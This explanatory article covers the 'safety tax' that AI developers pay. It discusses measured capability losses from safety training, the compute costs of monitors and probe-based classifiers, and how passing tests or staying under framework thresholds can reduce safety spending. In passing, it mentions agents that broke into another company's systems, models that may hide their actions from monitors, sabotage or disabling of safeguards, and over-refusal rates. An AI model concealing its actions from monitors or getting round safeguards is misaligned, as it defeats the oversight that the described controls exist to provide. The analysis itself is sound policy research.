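# The safety tax: whether AI developers who pass their own tests will keep paying for safety

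## What is the safety tax, and what is it paid in?

The safety tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safe, compared with building an equally capable system without the safety work. It is also called the alignment tax, alignment being the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. The tax can take the form of money, computing power ("compute"), staff time, months of delay, or worse performance on some tasks.

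A company with a chatbot ready for sale can sell it now, or wait three months while it trains the chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons and writes software that catches people who get round the refusals. The safety tax includes the three-month delay, the salaries, the computers that run the software every day from then on, and the customers who leave because the chatbot now refuses harmless questions about chemistry.

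The safety tax matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, so a company that bears the tax can lose sales to one that doesn't. Some people in these companies also expect the competition to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In that case, a developer delayed by a few months could lose much more than sales.

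### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the popularity of the phrase "safety tax". In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an advanced AI that does what its builders want will take longer to build, because it needs extra code and testing and because its builders cannot always do things the fastest way. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one that hurries but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, and one that takes every shortcut. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He argued by analogy that most of the cost of a rocket goes on keeping it from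 exploding, and that NASA has written nearly bug-free code at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. These analogies are decent evidence that care takes time, but weak evidence for the 50% figure, since in 2017 nobody had a careful AGI project and a careless one to compare.

The usual framing of the subject comes from a 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. He distinguished two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. Paying it requires the will to pay, and the summary of the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, mentions persuading individual companies and helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it requires research, either to make easily aligned algorithms competitive or to find ways to align the algorithms that are already the most competitive. Each response makes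 the other less necessary. A company might pay a 2% tax out of ordinary prudence, but a 200% tax would probably require something like a treaty.

The safety tax entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to release the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and none. In either case, a developer has little to decide about how much safety work to do. Most people in the field expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes, where a developer can make a system both safe and useful but can also gain by doing less safety work.

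Machine-learning researchers soon began to measure the tax and found that it can be negative. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared language models' test scores with and without a long prompt that cast them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. On one set of tests, given to models with extra training on computer code, the prompt lowered the small models' scores but noticeably raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a separate language test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size. About three months later, OpenAI's researchers took up the term in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. They had made InstructGPT by training the GPT-3 language model further on people's rankings of its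 answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They avoided most of the loss in ability that this extra training first caused, and they warned that developers might not adopt any technique with a high tax.

Much technical work since then has used the term narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it only for the general ability, in problem solving, coding or conversation, that a model loses when developers train it on safety examples. When a paper reports a safety tax of a few points on a benchmark, the figure usually covers only this loss. It leaves out the salaries, delay and running costs that a company must also count when deciding whether to pay.

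### What a developer pays in

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gives a more useful breakdown for that purpose in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His three taxes are almost the same as the categories in Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). *Three kinds of competitiveness* asks whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and date.

A **performance tax** is ability that the safe model lacks and the unsafe one has. Researchers usually report it as points lost on a benchmark, but Leike preferred to convert it into the extra computation the safe model needs, each time it answers, to match the unsafe model. If the safe model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, its computation doubles and the tax is 100%. For a model that needs four attempts, but only on one task in ten, Leike put the tax at 40%. By his own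 definition it should be 30%, because the model would have made one of the four attempts anyway.

The **development tax** is the researchers' time, the compute and the pay of the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT it was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the effort did not depend on the model's size, so in principle the percentage should fall as models grow, but he thought that in practice companies would assign larger teams to align larger models.

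The **time-to-deployment tax** is the wait between training a model and having one fit to sell. For GPT-3, the alignment work took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do a fairly good job in three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect the trend to last, since the old methods stop working once models do things that people struggle to check. How much the wait matters depends on the competition. Kokotajlo imagined a world in which the first AI past some level of ability improves itself very fast and takes control of the future. In that world, a project loses if its system arrives 100 days late, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. The cost of delay, meaning what a developer expects to lose in revenue, position or influence by moving later, is smaller in an ordinary market. Leike pointed out that delay has a cost even without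 a rival, because each day of waiting is a day without sales.

Leike suspected that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch supplier. He was much less worried about AI that does safety research inside a company, where no customers are comparing prices. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Ozzie Gooen argued in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) that developers of AI in general need not treat all of a system's actions alike. If a developer spends a hundred times the usual compute on the riskiest 0.1% of actions and nothing extra on the others, the tax on the whole system is about 10%. This works only if the developer can identify the risky actions in advance, or can design the work so that they all pass through one narrow channel.

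Some costs fit Leike's list poorly or only partly. The largest recurring one is probably running safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model, such as monitoring, access limits, isolation and safety training. Safety training is mostly a one-off expense, but a monitor uses compute for as long as the model runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that one such system used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

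Safety limits can also drive customers away. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with fairly strict limits, which got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out with fewer limits and attracted more users. Leike counted this as a performance tax, but noted that the products differed in other ways, so the limits may not explain the gap. Lost customers are a separate cost to the company, because their revenue may not return even after engineers loosen the limits.

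A company also earns nothing from a model it has paid to train but is holding back from sale. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because of its "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

However, some safety work makes a model more appealing to customers. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This result supports the view that commercial incentives will cover the safety tax, but only for work whose benefits customers notice. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and they notice at once when it doesn't. Few will notice a monitor that looks for stolen credentials or for someone assembling a pathogen,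 and those who do are mostly people whose legitimate requests it has blocked. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to spend less on this second kind of safety work.

### How much safety spending is enough

*Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the required safety tax rate as changing while a technology grows more powerful. If C is everything spent so far on making the technology capable, and S(C) is the total safety spending needed to keep it safe at that level, then the required rate is S(C) divided by C.

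How S grows with C depends on the problem. Some problems have a solution that engineers can find once and then keep applying with little extra effort, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals. For these, S rises and then levels off, so the tax rate falls as C grows. A total of 50 is a 50% tax on 100 of capability but a 5% tax on 1,000. Other problems grow with the technology. Each advance in computing opens new ways to break in, so spending on computer security has to keep rising. Most real cases combine a large problem that can be solved once with a smaller one that needs continuing work.

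Cotton-Barratt expected the typical curve to have a peak. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine use of known methods, which gives a steady long-run rate. In between, developers have to pay for both the safeguards and the research to find out which ones work. He ranked the peak's height as the main thing that makes it hard to get over. Coordination should be fairly easy if the rate never passes 0.1%, but it will be very hard if safety ever needs a thousand times the spending on capability. After height, he ranked how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the rate finally settles.

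He placed the peak for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He reasoned that systems about as intelligent as people have few ways to cause a catastrophe on the largest scale, and that by the time much stronger systems exist, earlier ones will have worked out much of the theory of how to control them. He held this view tentatively. AI will also do a growing share of both capability and safety research, so the required rate will rise if capability research is automated sooner.

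A simple example shows how a rising rate affects a company. Suppose a developer has spent 100 on capability and 10 on safety, which was enough. Its tax is 10% of capability spending but about 9% of its total budget of 110, so it matters which base companies use when they publish percentages. The developer now plans to spend another 100 on capability for a second model, which will be capable enough to require a 30% rate. Its total capability spending will be 200, so it needs to spend a total of 60 on safety, and it has spent only 10.

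| Second round | New capability spending | New safety spending | Overall rate after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its old habit | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Developer meets 30% and finds extra money | 100 | 50 | 30% |
| Developer meets 30% on its old budget of 110 | 69 | 41 | 30% |

The new rate applies to the whole 200, including the first 100, on which the developer paid only 10. So when the rate rises from 10% to 30%, the developer has to spend five times as much on safety in the second round as in the first. If it cannot raise more money, it has to cut capability spending by almost a third, while a rival that ignores the new rate cuts nothing. This calculation understates the developer's difficulty, because it assumes that money can buy safety whenever it is needed. Cotton-Barratt noted that researchers may be unable to start some kinds of safety work until models reach a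 certain level, and that other kinds take time whatever the budget.

Safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaced the single curve, which treats it as yes-or-no, with a set of contours like those on a map. Each contour shows the spending that keeps the risk at or below a given level. When engineers understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending makes the system much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, in which case the same 10% might leave a very small risk or a very large one, and the developer would not know which. Whether the contours draw together over time depends partly on whether developers can tell from tests, after spending the money, that they have dealt with the problem.

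### When the tax falls due

A frontier model is developed in several stages, and the safety tax takes a different form at each. In pretraining, thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text. The resulting model knows a great deal but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into an assistant in post-training. Leike listed the post-training steps for the models of his day: collect prompts, collect examples of good answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to score answers, train the first model against those scores, and have people evaluate the outcome. Most of what the early papers called the alignment tax came from post-training.

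Later models can write and run code during training, so the training run itself needs guarding, a part of the safety tax that Leike did not list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation between training jobs and the internet, and monitors that check the model's actions and any reasoning it shows. OpenAI estimated that the monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the work they check. It had also paused one type of training for two weeks while it tightened these controls.

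The next stage is internal testing, in which a developer runs or commissions evaluations of a model's abilities or behaviour. These tests take staff and compute, and a bad result can send the model back to an earlier stage. Testing often overlaps with a period of internal use, when the company's own staff work with the unreleased model. Internal use brings in no subscription money, so it is easy to leave off a list of costs, but it may carry some of the gravest risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) singles out AI systems widely used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Its remedies include code review, access restrictions and monitoring of what the models do.

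Running costs begin when a model is released. In 2024 Anthropic set out a four-layer plan for guarding its more dangerous models: limits on who gets access, software that screens questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a quick response when somebody finds a way through. These costs can change over time. OpenAI often launches with strict rules and a lot of compute for checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model.

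By the time the last test results come in, a developer has already paid most of the development tax on that model. Passing can then save it only further delay, the expense of running safeguards, and whatever it had planned to spend on safety for the next model.

### Who sets the bill

The "tax" metaphor suggests that safety takes only money, as LessWrong's entry warns. More importantly here, it suggests that someone enforces the spending. A government sets the rate of a real tax, collects it and punishes people who don't pay, but nobody does any of this for most safety spending. The developer estimates for itself how much it should spend, and people outside the company may have no way to tell if it spends less.

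Most frontier developers set their own safety tax through a safety framework, a published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the time GovAI, an AI governance research institute, published its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Governments have since built on these frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so the law now covers some of what was voluntary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs the company's practice, and in May 2026 it published a separate document explaining how that practice meets legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

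A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them, or once the developer can no longer rule out that it has. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic plans filters that are hard to trick, special access for trusted users whose work the filters would block, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. Another threshold covers AI that could double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic lists many more measures for it.

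Capability thresholds make the safety tax rise in steps. A model just below a threshold needs little more safety work than its predecessor did, while a slightly more capable model can need much more. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. Although OpenAI had no proof that Astra had reached that level, the possibility led it to extend monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. A significant number of OpenAI's research jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

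## How much does safety cost frontier developers?

Anyone with a few graphics chips can download an open model, train it to refuse harmful requests and compare its test scores before and after. Academic groups have therefore measured the performance tax far more often than any other part of the safety tax. Figures for running costs and research budgets are fewer and vaguer, and come from the companies or from unnamed insiders.

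### Lost ability

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used three open 32-billion-parameter models, s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all built from the same ordinary chatbot, Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal. The other, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, has long reasoning in place of the stock thought. They then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and tested its reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

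Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's average score on the three tests from 41% to 63%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. DirectRefusal cut that share to 0.8%, but it lowered the reasoning score to 32%, below its level before reasoning training. With SafeChain instead, the model lost only 7 points on reasoning but still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions. DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of the other two models by about 15 points. SafeChain had the worst results on LIMO-32B, which lost 8 points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

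The DirectRefusal run used very little compute, taking ten minutes on eight chips. Its method was also crude. It trained the model on a thousand harmful questions, with no ordinary ones mixed in to preserve its reasoning ability. Work from 2026 suggests that this method caused much of the loss.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the wording of the safety examples was part of the problem. A different model has usually written them, and a model that learns to imitate another's style may drift away from the habits that made it good at reasoning. So they had the model they were about to train rewrite each example in its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary. On s1.1-32B, with a slightly different set of tests, training on DirectRefusal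 in its original wording cut the reasoning score from 68% to 47%, while the rewritten examples cut it only to 60%. That improvement came with some loss of safety. The model responded safely to 82% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model past its refusals) after training on the rewritten examples, compared with 92% after training on the originals. A lighter kind of training, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone, did better still on the 7-billion-parameter version. With rewritten examples, its reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2% and its safety score from 38% to 99%.

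Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training algorithm in *SAVeR²*. They trained on safety and reasoning problems together, and at each step they computed one update to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the safety update pointed partly against the reasoning update, they subtracted the opposing part. For example, if the reasoning update pointed east and the safety update pointed northwest, they kept only the northward part of the safety update. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept almost the same average ability and scored far higher on safety.

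Some losses don't show in that average. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 40% to 34% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Sun and colleagues' model refused 22% of harmless prompts that look harmful, against 5% for the model without safety training, even after they had added training to reduce such refusals. The subtraction also protects only the abilities that the developer measures. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which describes a similar method, warns that the protection is local and not guaranteed for abilities outside the chosen reference tasks.

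Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while the model was still learning to predict text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. Their test poses a scenario, such as designing one's own successor, and offers an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. The base model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time without the extra text and 9% with it. Most of the benefit remained when they added the text only in the last 1% of base training, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. Some of that small drop may be noise, because each full run took about 20,000 chip-hours, too many for the researchers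 to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary by chance.

The table lists these results. The studies used different tests, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Ability, before and after | Safe or aligned answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63% → 32% | 40% → 99% |
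| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63% → 56% | 40% → 69% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, original wording | 68% → 47% | 28% → 97% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 68% → 60% | 28% → 94% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 66% → 65% | 44% → 93% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73% → 74% | 66% → 94% |
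| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B, after post-training | 1% synthetic text in pretraining | 49% → 45% | 66% → 91% |

It is hard to say how much of this applies to frontier systems. Xie and colleagues did not test models of 70 billion parameters or more, and Tice and colleagues describe theirs as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. The best evidence at scale comes from Sun and colleagues, whose run on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 needed 1,024 chips. The only measure of general ability they report is MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which the model's score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU is a poor measure of long reasoning, where Huang and colleagues found the damage.

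Frontier developers also mix safety training with much other training and can adjust the mixture until the scores recover, so a 31-point loss would probably never reach customers. But they train for much more than refusals. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to be honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting flaws in their reward signals, and the studies of small models don't measure how that training affects performance. A loss of a few points on standard benchmarks seems a reasonable guess for a careful developer, but the effect on the model's willingness to answer borderline questions is less certain.

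### Why ability is lost at all

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric theory of the loss. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that the model encodes concepts as directions in that space. One direction corresponds to safety, and moving the model's points along it makes the model safer. Each capability, such as algebra or coding, has its own direction, and together these span a flat region called the capability subspace. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the shadow that the safety direction casts on it:

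τ = ‖P_C v‖²

Here v is the safety direction, an arrow of length 1, and P_C is the operation that projects it onto the capability subspace C.

With a single capability, the tax rate can be shown in two dimensions. The capability is an arrow pointing east, and safety is an arrow of length 1 at some angle to it. The safety arrow's projection onto the east-west line has a length equal to the cosine of the angle, and the tax rate is the square of that length. The rate is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees, and 1 when the arrows point the same way.

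Training can move the model only a limited distance, B, before it differs too much from the original. If the developer allows no change in the capability, the model can move only at right angles to the capability direction, and the largest safety gain it can reach is B√(1−τ), where τ is the tax rate. When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, the rate is 0.25 and the largest gain is about 0.87B. The developer gives up 13% of the possible safety gain, and the model loses none of its ability. When the two directions coincide, the developer can't gain any safety without changing the capability.

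Squaring the cosine also removes its sign. When the arrows are 60 degrees apart, a full step along the safety arrow moves the model half a step east, which improves the capability. At 120 degrees, the same step moves it half a step west and makes the capability worse. Young treats the favourable case as a negative tax, but the rate is 0.25 in both cases, so a developer who knew only the rate could not tell whether the step would improve the capability or make it worse.

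The theory is most useful for predicting how the tax changes with model size. Young divides the tax into two parts. The first arises because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly by accident. It is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 such capabilities, that is about 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. The second part comes from the subject matter and does not shrink as models grow. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, where the knowledge that helps a legitimate chemist also helps someone making a poison. If this is right, the tax on algebra will keep falling as models grow, but the tax on chemistry will remain. That would be awkward for developers, since their capability thresholds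 apply to dangerous knowledge.

The theory assumes that models encode safety linearly. If they do not, the angles do not capture the trade-off. The theory also holds only for small changes to the model and for average behaviour, so it does not cover resistance to determined attackers, where Young expects the tax to be higher. Young proposes testing the prediction by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes, but does not run the experiment.

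### What safeguards cost to run

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute that the monitors cover, not of all its compute. Inference is running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters.

The 20% is a share of the monitored inference, so the total overhead depends on how much a company monitors. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 units of inference, the monitors need another 6 units, or 6% of its original compute. If it monitors only 5 units, they need 1. In August, OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and evaluations when they involved tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, plus every use of Astra with tools. The 20% is also an average, and the compute needed for monitoring varies substantially between workloads.

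Most of the monitoring is automatic. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). When one detects a possible problem, more expensive automated investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning it shows and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

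The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, according to a company spokesperson, the cost reflected internal research and OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was also monitoring all tool-using inference by Astra's outside customers, which used significant compute. OpenAI's older figure of up to 16% of total compute, for a system that checked content in some launches, has a different base, so the two percentages can't be added.

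Anthropic's misuse filters show how fast such a cost can fall. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for Claude's answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill*. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and inference cost rose by 23.7%. Anthropic estimated the overhead by sampling 1,000 real exchanges and counting the tokens each classifier would have to read and write.

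A year later Anthropic had a design that used less compute. A linear probe, a very simple detector that reads Claude's internal activity, screens all traffic. The model has already computed the numbers that the probe reads, so the probe adds almost no compute. Only the exchanges it flags go to a separate classifier, which judges question and answer together. *Exstill* gives Anthropic's estimate of the overhead as roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a hundredfold saving, but that compares the combined system with a small classifier running alone on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Overhead fell about 24-fold from the 2025 filters to the new ones.

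Google took a similar approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Its probe handles the clear cases and passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Exstill* puts the cost of this at roughly 2% of running Flash on everything, with better accuracy. Sending 8% of traffic to Flash can cost that little only if those cases are much cheaper to process than average.

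OpenAI's 20% will probably fall somewhat too, since OpenAI already uses cheap detectors as the first stage. But misuse filters check a conversation for a narrow set of subjects, while OpenAI's monitors have to track an agent through long sequences of actions and detect theft, sabotage or an attempt to switch off a safeguard. Monitoring agents may therefore stay expensive, particularly if models learn to conceal what they are doing.

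### The research budget

Research on aligning future models competes for chips with the monitors and filters that protect current ones. The best-known promise about this research came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

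Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Its sources said the leadership turned down requests for computing power. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to the magazine. The team published one substantial result in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". These accounts come from one side of a dispute, but they agree with each other, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

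The figure from MIT Technology Review's September 2026 interview with Mark Chen of OpenAI was a shift of 5 to 10% of the company's compute to safety. That share isn't directly comparable to the 20% OpenAI pledged in 2023, which covered only the compute it had secured by then. If its compute has since grown tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the current total, and 5 to 10% would be 2.5 to 5 times as much. The comparison also depends on what counts as safety. In the example above, a company that monitored 30% of its compute would use 6% of its total compute on monitors alone, so it could meet a 5% target without adding any compute for alignment research.

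### Spending where the danger is

If a developer concentrates a safeguard on a fraction p of all actions, and those actions cost k times as much, the total cost is (1 − p) + pk times what it was. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of actions cost a hundred times as much, the total is 0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099 times the original, a tax of about 10%. For that money, the developer could have several models check each other's work, use a slower model that it has vetted more heavily, or have a person read every line.

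If a cautious screen flags 1% of actions for protection instead of 0.1%, the tax rises from 10% to 99%. If the screen flags the right number but misses half of the dangerous ones, those go unprotected however much the developer spends on the rest. The probes at Anthropic and Google have this weakness too, because the stronger classifier checks only what the probe passes on. Companies already avoid this kind of guessing when they protect their money, by letting only a few employees use the bank account and making everyone else file a request. An AI developer could do the same for changes to the code that trains its next model.

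OpenAI's recent experience shows how hard it is to choose where to monitor. Until the summer of 2026 it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. It broadened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. For a new and more capable model, the hardest part of choosing may be knowing where the danger is.

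### What developers do not disclose

The published figures do not give a total cost for any company. Frontier developers do not routinely publish scores for the same model with and without its safety training, so outsiders have to guess the performance tax from small open models. OpenAI gives an overhead for the inference it monitors, but The Next Web noted that it had not said what share of its total compute this was. The August announcement says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not quantify either. Anthropic's 1% covers its misuse filters but not safety training, testing or the monitoring of its own agents.

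Staff costs are just as hard to see. A security engineer who isolates training jobs from the internet may count as safety staff at one company and as ordinary infrastructure staff at another. If the share of compute that OpenAI uses for monitoring halved next year, outsiders could not tell whether its engineers had made the monitors more efficient, as Anthropic's engineers did, or the company had started checking less.

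## Why might a passed test lead a developer to spend less on safety?

A model passes a test when its developer looks for a dangerous ability or behaviour and does not find it at a level the developer considers worrying. A pass makes delaying release, running safeguards and doing safety work for the next model look less necessary, and the developer can still save money by cutting back on any of them.

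A developer may spend less after its model passes a test because it now thinks the model is less dangerous, or because its own policy no longer requires the safeguard. Its staff may have seen so many good results that they no longer expect a bad one. Much of the harm that is still possible may also fall on people outside the company.

### What a pass does to the estimate of danger

A developer can compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it prevents. The safeguard is worth buying when

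chance of danger × loss the developer would bear × share of the risk removed > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model will cause a serious accident if nobody guards against it. The accident would cost the company $500 million. A monitoring system would remove 80% of the risk and cost $30 million. Before any testing, the monitoring is worth 0.20 × 0.80 × $500 million = $80 million, so the company should buy it.

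The company then runs a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 40 of them. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would pass. So 800 models would pass in total, and 40 of them, or 5%, would be dangerous. After a pass, the monitoring is worth only 0.05 × 500 × 0.80 = 20, which is less than it costs, so the company should skip it.

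This is a sensible use of evidence if the test actually flags 80% of dangerous models. If it flags only 40%, then 120 dangerous models would pass alongside the 760 safe ones, and a model that passes would have a 14% chance of being dangerous. The monitoring would then be worth about 55, and the company should buy it.

| What the company knows | Chance of danger | Value of the monitoring | Worth buying at 30? |
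|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | 80 | Yes |
| Pass on a test that flags 80% of dangerous models | 5% | 20 | No |
| Pass on a test that flags 40% of dangerous models | 14% | 55 | Yes |
| Fail on a test that flags 80% of dangerous models | 80% | 320 | Yes |

The monitoring pays for itself when the chance of danger is above 30 ÷ (500 × 0.80) = 7.5%. A pass brings a 20% chance down to that level only if the test flags at least about 69% of dangerous models. The company can't tell from a pass whether its test is that good. To find out, it would have to try the test on models it already knows to be dangerous, and it may have few of those. A good deal of evidence shows that tests miss problems.

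Whether monitoring is worth buying also depends on the starting estimate. If the next model is more capable and the company thinks the chance of danger is 35% instead of 20%, a pass on the good test lowers that to about 10%, and monitoring is worth buying again. The threshold is a starting estimate of about 28%. A company that skipped monitoring on the last model because that model passed should therefore redo the calculation for the next one, even if the new model passes the same test.

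Developers are more likely to keep a safeguard after a passed test if it is cheaper. At a 5% chance of danger, the company should keep any monitoring that costs less than 20. Anthropic cut the running cost of its misuse filters about 24-fold in a year. The same reduction would lower the cost of monitoring here to 1.25, making it worth keeping until the chance of danger fell below about 0.3%.

### Rules with a line in them

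Companies rarely have reliable numbers for this kind of calculation. Their safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead, and a test result below the threshold removes the requirement to pay for the safeguards tied to it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the clearest example. Google tests its models against a list of Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to a disaster.

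OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves more room for judgement. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If the model stays below those scores, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group may "recommend no further action" or ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials run by outsiders. A result below the High level usually also applies to models derived from the tested model, such as a smaller one trained to imitate it. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

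The safety requirements increase sharply above the line. A model that reaches the High level for hacking needs tighter security, protection against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a score is close to the line, the people judging it know that placing the model above the line could stop the project, while placing it below would require almost nothing of the company.

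Both companies make the step a little more gradual. OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, with lighter requirements. One covers the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Google can go ahead with a model that reaches this level if safeguards have reduced the risk, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it harmful. Google must still consider its security adequate, but otherwise a good enough result on tests of behaviour can replace the safeguards.

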